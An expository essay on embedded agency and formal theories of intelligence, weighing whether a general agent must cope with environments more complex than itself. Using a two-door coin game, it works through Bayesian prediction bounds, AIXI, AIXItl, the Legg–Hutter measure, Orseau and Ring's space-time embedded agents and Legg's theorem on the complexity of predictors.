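# Must an intelligent agent cope with environments more complex than itself?

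## What does it mean for an environment to be more complex than an agent?

Formal theories of intelligence usually distinguish an agent, which receives observations and chooses actions, from its environment, which is everything that determines the agent's observations and rewards, given its actions. Several of the best-known theories also assume that the agent can represent every environment it might meet. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, weighs all computable environments at once. But a real agent, such as a person, an animal or a robot, is a small part of the world it acts in, and it shares that world with others about as capable as itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents embedded and lists being smaller than their environments as one of their features.

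Whether general intelligence requires an agent to cope with environments more complex than itself depends largely on what "complex" means, and so does what a theory of such coping would look like. The word has at least four meanings here, and an argument that is sound for one can fail for another.

### A coin behind one of two doors

An agent faces two doors. Each round, a machine puts a coin behind one of them. The agent opens a door, keeps the coin if it is there, and sees where the coin was even if it chose the wrong door. The action is the choice of door, the observation is the coin's location, and the reward is one coin or nothing. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, after any history, such as "open the door where the coin was last time".

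Suppose the agent assumes that the coin follows a repeating three-round pattern. The eight possible patterns, from left-left-left to right-right-right, make up the agent's hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it can assign belief. Its prior is the belief it starts with, here 1/8 on each pattern. After each round, a Bayesian agent multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. Because each pattern allows only one outcome per round, this eliminates the patterns that don't match what happened. If the true pattern is left-right-right, four hypotheses remain after the first round, two after the second, and one after the third.

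### Four senses of "more complex"

One measure of complexity is description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The pattern left-right-right takes a very short program. A machine that works through a fixed list of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible lists. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, calculates that with an alphabet of three symbols, fewer than 1 in 3 to the power *c* of all strings of a given length have a program more than *c* symbols shorter than the string. For *c* = 10, this is fewer than 1 in 59,000.

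Complexity can also be measured by memory, using the number of states, which are the different situations the environment has to distinguish to continue correctly. The three-round pattern has three states. A machine that puts the coin on the left in every round except each 2^1000th has a program about one line long, but it has 2^1000 states and needs a thousand bits of memory to count the rounds.

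Computing time need not rise or fall with either of these measures. If the coin is on the left whenever the next digit of pi is even, the program is still short, but each new digit takes more work to compute as the game goes on. The list of a million tosses is very long, but the only work is looking up the next entry.

Complexity can also be measured by level of computability. Suppose the coin is on the left in round *n* if the *n*th program in some standard listing ever halts. This rule fits in one sentence, but Turing's proof on the halting problem shows that no program can follow it. Demski and Garrabrant describe levels above ordinary programs using oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions ordinary programs can't. Machines at one level can determine whether machines at the level below halt, but none can determine this for its own level. AIXI is at a higher level than the environments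 it considers, because they are computable and it is not.

One construction shows the difference between the last two senses. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, asks whether a program could predict the yes-or-no decisions of every possible decider. If one could, we could build a new decider that takes a number *k*, runs the predictor to find how decider number *k* would answer question number *k*, and gives the opposite answer. Given its own number, this decider would have to contradict itself, so the predictor can't exist. Lloyd then puts a time limit on the deciders and counts a failure to answer in time as a no. This makes the prediction problem computable, but the same argument shows that any general predictor must sometimes take longer than the decider it is predicting. Description length has little to do with this result, because the new decider is only a few instructions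 longer than the predictor.

### When the part has a longer description than the whole

Whether an agent can be more complex than the world that contains it depends on how complexity is measured. The agent can have a longer description than the world, but it can't have more memory, because the world has at least as many states as the agent.

A complete set can be simpler to describe than one of its members. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted in *The Beginning and the End* (2013), argues that this is true of the whole numbers, because a trivial program lists them all, while a typical number of a million digits takes about a million digits to specify. Schmidhuber applies the same idea to universes. His program runs the first possible program on every second step, the second on every second one of the remaining steps, and so on down the list, so it eventually computes every moment of every computable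 universe. The program is very short, but almost every universe in its output has a very long description, and so, presumably, do many of the agents living in them.

However, a program that produces everything does not identify any particular part of it. For this reason, Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) uses two programs, one that generates the universe and another that extracts a given subject's observations from it. Together they describe what the subject sees, and the second can be much longer than the first. An agent can therefore be a tiny part of its universe and still have a longer description than the universe does.

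This matters for the argument about embedded agents because it means that being small does not by itself prevent an agent from knowing the true laws of the world. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that, on some definitions, an agent smaller than the world could know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

### Fitting inside one's own head

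The same authors also write that "an agent can't fit inside its own head." They reason that an exact model of the environment would have to include a model of the agent, and this self-model would be as big as the whole agent.

In terms of description length, a system can contain a complete description of itself. A quine, for example, is a program that takes no input and prints its own complete text. It consists of instructions and data that spells those instructions out. The instructions use the data twice, once to print the instructions and once, in quotation marks, to print the data itself. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare builds the equivalent Turing machine, called SELF, which ignores its input and halts with its own description on the tape. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses Kleene's recursion theorem to show that any deterministic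 system capable of universal computation can hold a complete description of itself. Demski and Garrabrant also use quining in an example where an agent and its universe are two short programs that refer to each other's source code.

Svozil states that even a complete self-description, such as a quine has, doesn't let a program predict everything it will do, because the halting problem still rules out some predictions. The remark about the head is persuasive when applied to running the description rather than storing it.

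One way to compare an agent with its environment is by memory. An agent with 1,000 bits of memory can be in 2^1000 states. If the rest of the world adds even one bit, the world can be in 2^1001 states, too many for the agent to represent each with a different state of its own. The agent therefore can't keep a complete, current picture of a world that includes itself.

*Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) shows that a computer could simulate the entire universe that contains it, under two assumptions. The first is that a program can compute the universe's evolution, and the second is that the universe contains a universal computer whose memory can grow as needed. The recursion theorem then supplies a program that halts after computing the full state of the universe, including the computer, at a chosen future moment. One would expect the program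 never to halt, because the computer has to simulate a computer that simulates its own universe, and so on. It does halt, but only after the moment it was simulating has passed. Wolpert claims only that this is logically possible, and doesn't argue that our universe meets the conditions. So an agent may be able to simulate itself in full detail if its memory can grow and it can wait for the result, but it cannot do so with a fixed memory and in real time.

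### Representing, predicting and acting

"Coping with" an environment is as loose a phrase as "complex". It can mean representing the environment exactly, predicting what it will do, or acting well in it, and an agent may do one of these without the others.

Representing an environment, predicting it and doing well in it are separate abilities. In the pi game, an agent can know the machine's rule exactly and still be able only to guess where the coin will be in round one quadrillion, if it has just a second to think. In the game with the 2^1000-round counter, an agent with no memory, which represents and predicts nothing, can open the left door every time and miss only one coin in 2^1000. An agent can also predict perfectly and do terribly. Suppose that opening the left door in the first round jams both doors for good. An agent that opens it will from then on correctly predict that it will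 get nothing.

The best-understood of the three is prediction, and the central result takes only a few lines. The usual score is log-loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs 0.69, and 0 costs infinity. Losses add up over time, so the total for a whole sequence *x* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to *x*. A Bayesian's probability for *x* is the average over its hypotheses, each counted with its prior weight:

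M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Let P be the true environment and w its prior weight. Then M(x) ≥ w·P(x), and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln P(x) + ln(1/w).

The left side is the Bayesian predictor's total loss, and −ln P(x) is the loss of a predictor that used the true distribution P from the start. The first loss exceeds the second by at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence is. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the same derivation in an appendix.

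With the eight patterns, w = 1/8 and the bound is ln 8, or about 2.08. The agent's total excess loss equals this bound. In each of the first three rounds, half of the surviving patterns have left next and half have right, so the agent gives probability 1/2 to what happens and loses ln 2, or about 0.69. After that only one pattern remains, and the agent loses nothing more. Over a million rounds, the average excess is about two millionths per round.

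The bound also shows that description length matters for finding the right hypothesis. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* argues for giving each environment the prior weight 2^−K, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. The excess loss is then at most 0.69 times K. The formula does not include the memory or time needed to compute with the hypothesis.

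All this depends on w being above zero. At w = 0 the bound is infinite, which is to say that the guarantee is void. Let the true pattern be left-left-left-right, with a period of four. The agent sees three lefts, becomes certain of left-left-left, and in the fourth round gives probability zero to what it sees. Its loss is infinite, and it has no hypothesis left to turn to. (A prior that allows for noise fails less abruptly, though it can still go wrong.)

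A learning problem is realizable when the true environment is in the hypothesis class. A prior has a grain of truth when it assigns the true environment a probability above zero. The two conditions are equivalent for a finite or countable class in which every member has positive probability, but they can differ when the class is continuous. For example, an agent that spreads its belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin has the true bias in its class but assigns it probability zero. The ln(1/w) bound is then infinite, so Hutter needs a separate bound for continuous classes.

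Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the class the agent considers, a rather weak assumption when that class is as large as the set of all computable environments. That seems fair if we ignore the resources an agent would need to represent the class, and the thesis openly disregards limits on computation. Demski and Garrabrant object that a theory of this kind defines rationality in terms of an agent far bigger than the environment it has to learn about. Even the agent at the two doors has to keep track of eight patterns to be sure of including the real one.

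An agent's actions are usually judged by regret, which is how much worse the agent did than a stated comparison. The choice of comparison can even change the sign of the regret. Over nine rounds of left-right-right, the Bayesian agent guesses three times and then gets everything right, for an average of 7.5 coins. The best possible policy gets all nine, so the agent's regret against it is 1.5. The best fixed choice in hindsight, always opening the right door, gets six, so the agent's regret against it is minus 1.5. Leike's thesis measures regret against the optimal policy. For prediction, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) measures regret in log-loss against the best member of the hypothesis class, and bounds it by the logarithm of the number of members. This bound holds even if the truth is not in the class, because the inequality above holds for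 every hypothesis in the mixture, true or false. But if all the hypotheses are bad, an agent can meet the bound and still predict badly.

Low regret in prediction does not carry over to low regret in action, as the jammed doors show. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* makes few assumptions, but one is that the predictor's decisions do not influence the environment. Many video games come close to the spirit of this assumption because a player who loses can start again, but a robot that has driven off a cliff, an example from Leike's thesis, cannot try again and learn from its mistake. Realizability also matters more for action. AIXI's predictions have bounded loss relative to any computable predictor even if the world is not computable, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that the existing optimality results for its actions all assume that the true environment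 is in the class.

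## Why might general intelligence require coping with such environments?

The argument that general intelligence requires coping with environments more complex than the agent is mainly a criticism of one family of theories. In these theories, an agent considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans as if thinking took no time or resources. The strength of the criticism depends on exactly what these theories guarantee.

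### Solomonoff's predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a single method for predicting every computable sequence. Take a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and feed it a program made of coin flips. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so short programs are far more likely than long ones. The prior probability of a sequence *x* is the probability that the machine's output begins with *x*:

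M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Up to a constant factor, this equals the Bayesian mixture with prior weights 2^−K, whose excess log-loss is at most 0.69 times the Kolmogorov complexity K of the true environment. When each round has two outcomes, the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability is at most half the expected excess loss in that round. Adding up the rounds gives Solomonoff's error bound:

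expected total squared error ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K ≈ 0.35 K.

If the shortest program for the environment has 100 bits, the total is at most 35. The predicted and true probabilities therefore differ by 0.1 or more in at most about 3,500 rounds on average, even if the game never ends.

### AIXI

AIXI adds actions to this predictor. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line, which in slightly simplified notation is:

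aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum covers only programs that, given the agent's actions a₁…aₘ, output exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. This sequence includes everything the agent has already seen, so programs inconsistent with that history are excluded. The square bracket is the total reward from the current round *k* to the last round *m*. Each Σ over *o* and *r* averages over what the environment might do next, and each max represents the agent then taking the best action. Finally, arg max returns the best current action rather than its value.

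For example, suppose the coin at the two doors has followed the pattern left-right-right twice, one round remains, and only two programs fit this history. One is 20 bits long and repeats the pattern, and the other is 25 bits long and puts the coin on the right from now on. Their weights are 2^−20 and 2^−25, a ratio of 32 to 1, so AIXI opens the left door.

The formula has no term for computation time. An agent of this kind that already knows the map would immediately name the shortest route through a thousand towns, a problem that real computers can't always solve in a reasonable time. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* discusses this example and calls such a "solution" unacceptable from a performance perspective.

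No program can compute AIXI's choices, so a world that contains a second AIXI lies outside AIXI's hypothesis class. The two-door example shows why, at least for a version of AIXI that looks only one round ahead. If a program could compute AIXI's choices, a machine could run it before each round and put the coin behind the door AIXI won't choose. This machine would be a computable environment, so AIXI would give it some positive prior weight *w*, and that weight would never fall below *w* because the machine hypothesis would always predict correctly. AIXI would never find the coin, so the reward it expects from the predicted door would fall towards zero. The reward it expects from the other door would stay at *w* or more, because the machine hypothesis puts the coin there. AIXI would therefore eventually choose the other door, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its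 choices.

Hutter describes AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but with no sign of when it has done so.

The guarantees for AIXI's actions are weaker than those for its predictions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists two in *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of part of Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*. The first is that AIXI has the highest possible expected reward in an environment drawn at random from Solomonoff's prior, but this is nearly true by definition. The second concerns a modified AIXI that repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts as if it were true. This agent eventually does about as well as possible in any environment that a program with access to random numbers can produce. According to MIRI,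 it is unknown whether AIXI acts well in an environment outside its class.

### What a computable version costs

In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) constructs a computable variant of AIXI called AIXItl. It outperforms every other agent whose program has at most *l* bits and takes at most *t* steps per round. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes the basic method, which is to run all 2^l programs in every round and use the one with the best output. Each round takes time on the order of t·2^l.

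If AIXItl's limit on program length, *l*, is 100 bits (about a dozen letters of text) and each program runs for a millionth of a second, one action takes about 10^24 seconds, or about three million times the age of the universe. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proposes alternatives and mentions that AIXItl works only if rewards are never negative.

AIXItl is computable, but it needs about 2^l times as long as the agents it outperforms, so those agents would not include a second AIXItl. Here too, the guarantee applies to a very large agent compared with much smaller ones.

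### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned the same ideas into a measure of intelligence. Informally, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it does well in a wide range of environments. Formally, the score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, and the definition allows only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. A suitably adjusted AIXI has the highest possible score.

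Simple environments get much larger weights. If the rules of chess take 10,000 bits to describe, playing chess perfectly adds at most 2^−10,000 to the score. Learning to open the left door when the coin is always behind it might add 2^−20. A program that can do only this would score higher than a program that can only play chess, even perfectly.

The Legg–Hutter measure counts a computable agent's performance in environments more complex than the agent, including some that contain copies of it. If the agent's shortest program has 1,000 bits, the measure's sum includes infinitely many environments with longer descriptions, although each has a weight below 2^−1000. The sum also includes a machine that runs a copy of the agent's program and puts the coin behind the door the agent won't open. This machine's program is only a few instructions longer than the agent's.

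The criticism does not apply equally to the whole family. The definition of intelligence covers complex environments, but no such environment can contain the best agent by that definition. The measure also leaves out how much computation an agent needs. Two agents with the same policy get the same score, even if one answers in a second and the other takes a billion years.

### The argument step by step

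The case against these theories has five steps:

1. A general agent must do well in the worlds it may actually meet.
2. Those worlds contain the agent itself, its future self, other agents and computers.
3. An agent cannot represent such a world exactly.
4. The known guarantees for action hold only in environments that the agent can represent.
5. These guarantees therefore tell us nothing about how well an agent will do in the worlds it may actually meet.

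If this is right, a theory of general intelligence needs guarantees of another kind.

The opening step is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but it emphasizes real worlds instead of all computable ones. Demski and Garrabrant describe what those worlds contain by comparing two characters. Alexei plays a video game using a screen and buttons, and he can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as everything else, so other parts of the world can damage, copy or predict her.

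An agent's future self is a less obvious item on the list. The AIXI formula represents it only by the later max signs, on the assumption that AIXI will always choose by the same rule and with the same unlimited computing power. A person who plans ten years ahead can't assume this, because they will know things when they carry out the plan that they don't know now. MIRI points out that a Bayesian agent avoids this difficulty only by being large enough at the start to consider everything it might later learn.

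Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, argues in an interview on the podcast AXRP that an agent can't represent a world more complex than itself. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, she says, so each must take less computation than the agent as a whole. If an agent has one second per round to run a thousand hypotheses, each gets a thousandth of a second on average. A world that contains another agent of the same kind needs at least a full second of computation per round, so the first agent doesn't have time to run an exact model of it alongside its other hypotheses.

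A similar argument works for memory but not for description length, since an agent can store a complete description of itself even if it can't run the description in time to act.

Self-reference can prevent an agent from modeling its environment accurately even when the environment's size does not. MIRI gives the example of someone who wants to draw an accurate map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and are determined to prove it wrong, so they will build the road somewhere other than where the map shows it, however large the map is.

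A Bayesian agent's predictions have bounded loss relative to each of its hypotheses, even if none is true, but this guarantee can mean little. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin to choose between a left and a right door. The agent has only two hypotheses: the machine chooses left with probability 2/3, or with probability 1/3. Each left doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and each right halves them. After 10,000 rounds, one side typically leads by around 100, which makes the odds about 2^100 to 1. But the lead keeps returning to zero, so the agent becomes almost certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and never settles. Even so, its total log-loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than ln 2.

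MIRI lists such endless oscillation among the problems that can arise when the truth is outside the class. Estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes can also be badly wrong. In the example, the oscillation doesn't reduce the agent's winnings, because no policy averages better than half against a fair coin. But if a safe third door paid 0.6 coins every time, the agent would keep passing it up for a gamble worth 0.5.

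Kosoy and MIRI describe the underlying fault differently. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy says that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity, because they assign all their probability to hypotheses with this property. MIRI warns against reading AIXI as assuming that the world is computable, because the bound on its prediction loss doesn't depend on that assumption. MIRI's reading is fair for prediction, but Kosoy's seems more accurate for action, because an agent that chooses actions by their expected reward relies on the hypotheses themselves, including what they imply about actions it never tries.

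The argument shows less than its wording may suggest, because an agent may do very well in a world even without a proven guarantee that it will.

### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring made an earlier attempt to build a theory around the same complaint in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They object that AIXI, if anyone tried to build it, would compute forever and never act. They then consider Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, a 1995 definition that starts from a particular computer. Each program that fits on the computer gets a fixed time per round, say a hundredth of a second, and if it hasn't chosen an action by then, a default one is used. The best agent is the program with the highest expected score. This definition accounts for limited resources, but it still places the computer outside the environment, where nothing can break it or switch it off.

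Orseau and Ring remove the remaining separation in two stages. In a space-embedded agent, the code and memory are part of the environment. The agent proposes its own next version, but the environment decides what the next version actually is. A separate and unlimited computer still runs the code. In a space-time-embedded agent, the environment runs the code as well, so it also determines how much thinking the agent gets to do. The value of such an agent is

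V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over all possible πₜ.

π₁ is the string of bits that the programmers put into the world at the start, and πₜ is what that string has become by step *t*. The function ρ is the best available estimate of the probability of each next state of the world. The utility *u* scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ keep the total finite. The best agent is the π₁ with the highest value among all strings of at most *l* bits.

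Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has no max signs for later rounds, because once the programmers have chosen π₁, the laws of the world determine what follows. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. The agent begins as a small square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart has the longest expected survival, whether the agent learns to dodge gliders or the heart survives in some other way.

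The definition also avoids the paradoxes of self-reference, because it only compares the results of different starting strings and doesn't require the agent to predict itself. The winner may or may not reason about itself.

MIRI objects that someone has to make this comparison. Under the definition, a sort of super-intelligent designer looks at reality from outside and chooses an agent to put into it, but an embedded agent can't step outside the universe to do the same. This is a correct criticism of the definition as a guide to reasoning, but the definition is still useful as a standard. It gives a clear meaning to doing well in a world that contains the agent and everything it computes, without assuming that the agent has a model of that world.

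### Two conclusions of different strength

The strong conclusion is that a general agent must model environments at least as complex as itself, and the weaker one is that it must do well in them, whether or not it fully models them.

In the 2018 forum discussion of *Embedded World-Models*, one commenter argues that an agent whose model is smaller than the world can't act optimally. The argument rests on the Conant–Ashby theorem, which states that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." How much that theorem proves is a separate question. So is the relevance of Legg's theorem that some sequences of limited complexity can't be predicted by any simple predictor.

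Taken literally, the strong conclusion also conflicts with the argument for it. If no agent can exactly represent a world that contains it, and a general agent must do so, then there can be no general agents. Anyone keeping the strong conclusion therefore has to allow approximate models, at least for agents that run on ordinary computers.

The five steps support only the weak conclusion, which is the one Kosoy draws. In the AXRP interview, she proposes letting a hypothesis describe some features of the world and leave the others open.

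### Isn't every theory an idealisation?

Hutter defends AIXI as a "gold standard" at which practical programs should aim, much as physicists study frictionless planes even though none exist. He also points to an approximation that learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and the video game Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules.

MIRI accepts most of this. It says a theory can describe something nobody could run, as long as the theory explains something that also matters for agents people could run. But it objects that AIXI solves a different problem. An embedded agent must approximate Bayesian updating over a good enough set of hypotheses, but it must also deal with self-reference and with not knowing the consequences of its own beliefs.

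A commenter in the discussion of *Embedded World-Models* goes further and argues that no theory of this type can guide an embedded agent. Under an ideal theory, an agent should typically search all practical strategies for the best one. But this search is not itself a practical strategy, and any real agent is just one of the strategies being searched. A strong chess player may play much like someone who consults every chess player in the world and weighs their advice by past results, but doesn't choose moves that way.

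Another participant replies with the example of minimax search, which plays through every possible continuation of a chess game. Nobody can complete it, but programs that search a few moves ahead and then estimate who is winning play well. The critic answers that many methods can approach the same ideal, and we can't tell from the ideal which of them will be good when cut short. His example is pi. Ten terms of the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … give 3.04, while ten terms of another, 3 + 4/(2·3·4) − 4/(4·5·6) + …, give 3.1418.

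Comparing AIXI to a frictionless plane suggests where the idealisation breaks down. A real plane behaves more like the ideal one as its surface becomes smoother. More computing power does not bring agents closer to AIXI's situation in the same way, because the other agents in the world, and each agent's future self, also get more power. Extra power does help a chess player approach the ideal against a fixed program, which may be why the chess example seems so convincing.

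### Can't the agent ignore most of the world?

The two doors could be in a room with a window onto a busy street. Describing the street might take trillions of bits, but an agent loses nothing by ignoring it if nothing outside affects the coin. People ignore irrelevant detail like this all the time. The objection is sound, and it counts heavily against requiring a complete model.

The option of ignoring the street is less helpful to the theories under attack, because a standard Bayesian agent can't take it. Its hypotheses have to assign probabilities to everything it observes, and it judges them on all of those predictions. Suppose the agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Hypothesis A predicts the coin perfectly but loses 12 bits per round on the street. Hypothesis B treats the coin as a fair toss, which loses one bit per round, but loses only 10 bits on the street. B therefore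 loses one bit less than A in total, so the odds shift towards B by a factor of two every round. After 20 rounds the agent favours B by about a million to one, and its predictions of the coin are little better than chance.

AIXI avoids this problem because its class also contains a hypothesis that combines the best of both. A small agent may not have room for such a hypothesis, so it needs a theory of what it can safely leave out. MIRI considers finding such a theory an open problem. People think in terms of tables and chairs instead of atoms, but standard probability theory offers little guidance on how to move between such levels, or what to do when they contradict each other.

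Other agents can also change what is safe to ignore. A rival who wants to keep the coins could put each one on the left or right according to the colour of the last car that passed. An agent that never looks out of the window would then find only half of them.

### General over which environments?

No agent does well in every environment. Orseau and Ring observe that once the environment contains the agent's code, every agent has some environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1. The agent can't improve its reward by acting differently, because the reward depends only on its code. Any claim of generality therefore has to exclude some environments. A defender of AIXI could say that the theory excludes environments that aren't computable, and that a smaller agent may likewise exclude those too complex for it.

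This defence is too permissive because it makes every agent general. The agent that knows only the eight three-round patterns does well in every environment it can represent. If we choose the class of environments to suit the agent, even a thermostat counts as general. The class has to consist of the environments an agent may meet, which include other agents and computers, whether or not it can represent them.

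In the discussion of *Embedded World-Models*, one participant objects to making this kind of world the standard case. A system might spend all night planning mail truck routes for drivers to follow in the morning. This planning is surely intelligent, even though it happens apart from the acting. The argument allows for this, since it requires only that a general agent can also cope when thinking and acting happen in the same place and compete for time.

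Some limit is still necessary to exclude environments that penalize an agent for being the agent it is. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy says her own theory requires that what happens to an agent not depend on what it would have done in a situation that has probability zero. This restricts how an environment may respond to the agent, but not how complex the environment may be.

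## Must a good predictor or controller be as complex as what it faces?

A theorem linking an agent's complexity to its environment's would make it easier to defend the strong conclusion that a general agent must model environments at least as complex as itself. Such theorems exist for prediction, control and agents that pursue goals. How far they support the conclusion depends on their definitions of complexity and success.

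### A sequence that always does the opposite

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) studies programs that read a sequence of bits and predict the next one. A predictor must answer 0 or 1 whatever bits it has read, but it can use as much time and memory as it needs. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are correct.

Every such predictor fails on some sequence. We can construct such a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far, starting with none, and making the next bit the opposite of its prediction. The predictor will be wrong in every round.

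Suppose a rule predicts that each bit will repeat the last one, and its first prediction is 0. If every bit is the opposite of what the rule predicts, the sequence is 101010…. A rule that repeats the bit from two rounds ago learns this sequence, and it also learns constant sequences. But if its first two predictions are 0, it is wrong in every round of 11001100….

These sequences are hardly more complex than the predictors they defeat. A program for the opposite sequence consists of the predictor's own program and a few instructions that run it and flip its answers. If those instructions take *c* bits, then

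K(opposite sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and *c* is the same for every predictor. Now suppose that a predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of at most *n*. It doesn't learn its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above *n*. Therefore

K(predictor) > n − c.

If *c* is 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of up to 10,000 bits of complexity must itself have more than 9,900.

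### How much complexity is enough?

A predictor of slightly more than *n* bits can learn to predict any endless sequence generated by a program of at most *n* bits. Some programs of that size generate endless sequences and others stall, and no general method can tell which will stall. Legg's construction therefore gives the predictor one extra number, *h*, the number of these programs that never stall. Before each round, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until *h* of them have output a bit for that round. It then takes the first of these, in alphabetical order, whose earlier output matches the history, and predicts that program's next bit. After enough rounds, every program that will stall has done so, and every endless program that generates a different sequence has contradicted the history, so the predictor makes no more mistakes.

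There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of at most *n* bits, so *h* takes about n + 1 bits to write down, plus about 2·log₂(n + 1) to mark where it ends. For *n* = 1,000 the total is about 1,021 bits, plus a constant for the instructions. Almost all of the predictor's complexity is in *h*. No program can calculate *h* for every *n*, because a predictor using it would need only about log₂ n bits, which contradicts the lower bound.

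Legg shows that for every *n*, there is a single sequence with a complexity of about *n* that no predictor shorter than *n* bits can learn. The proof uses a "meta-predictor" that runs all predictors shorter than *n* bits and copies the prediction of whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of the meta-predictor's prediction, so the current leader is wrong in every round. A predictor that made only finitely many mistakes would eventually take the lead and then keep making mistakes, so none of the shorter predictors can learn the sequence.

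However, such sequences take extremely long to compute. Legg also describes one short, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose first *n* bits take fewer than 2^n steps to compute, for all *n* beyond some point. A sequence that only complex predictors can learn must therefore take at least 2^n steps for infinitely many *n*. At *n* = 100, a computer running a billion steps per second would need about 40 trillion years to complete that many steps, so no real machine that hides coins behind doors works this way.

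The short predictor is also impractical, because after *n* bits it runs every program of at most *n* bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. Legg points out that the opposite-sequence argument also works for time and memory, since flipping a bit takes almost no extra time or memory. A predictor that takes one second per round fails on some sequence that takes only slightly more than a second per round to generate. In this form the theorem applies to real predictors, for example when an opponent can run a copy of the agent.

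### Proofs about predictors

The lower bound also limits what anyone can prove about powerful predictors. Given a set of axioms that yields only true statements, one can write a program that searches all the proofs from these axioms for a proof that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. If the program finds one, it prints that predictor.

This search program is short because, apart from a fixed part, it contains only the number *n*, which takes roughly log₂ n bits. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of the predictor it printed. But that predictor's complexity must be more than n − c, so when *n* is large it can't have so short a description. No such proof can therefore exist for large *n*, even though the predictors do. Legg estimates that for reasonable axioms this limit applies once *n* is above about 1,000, and concludes that developing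 very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

That conclusion seems too broad, because the result rules out proofs of only one kind of guarantee. The proof that a Bayesian's excess loss is at most ln(1/w) takes a few lines, whatever the hypotheses are.

The statistician A. P. Dawid made a related argument about probabilistic forecasts in 1985. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. According to Legg, Dawid observed that every forecasting system fails to be calibrated on some sequences, but did not address how complex those sequences are. In one such sequence, it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so every day with a 30% forecast is wet. Legg's theorem implies that such sequences need be hardly more complex than the forecaster.

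### Limits of Legg's theorem

The theorem is about predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A much simpler agent may still learn the sequences it is likely to meet. For example, a short program can find the shortest repeating block that fits the history and predict that the block will keep repeating. This program learns every repeating sequence, including a list of a million random coin tosses repeated forever. Each mistake rules out at least one block length, so the program makes fewer than a million mistakes on that sequence.

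Legg's standard of success is also unusual, because a predictor counts as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, no matter how many it makes before then. Suppose we take a sequence that only complex predictors can learn, put its bits in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and fill all the other rounds with zeros. A predictor that always answers 0 makes at most 19 mistakes in the first million rounds, but by Legg's definition it doesn't learn the new sequence, because it never stops making them.

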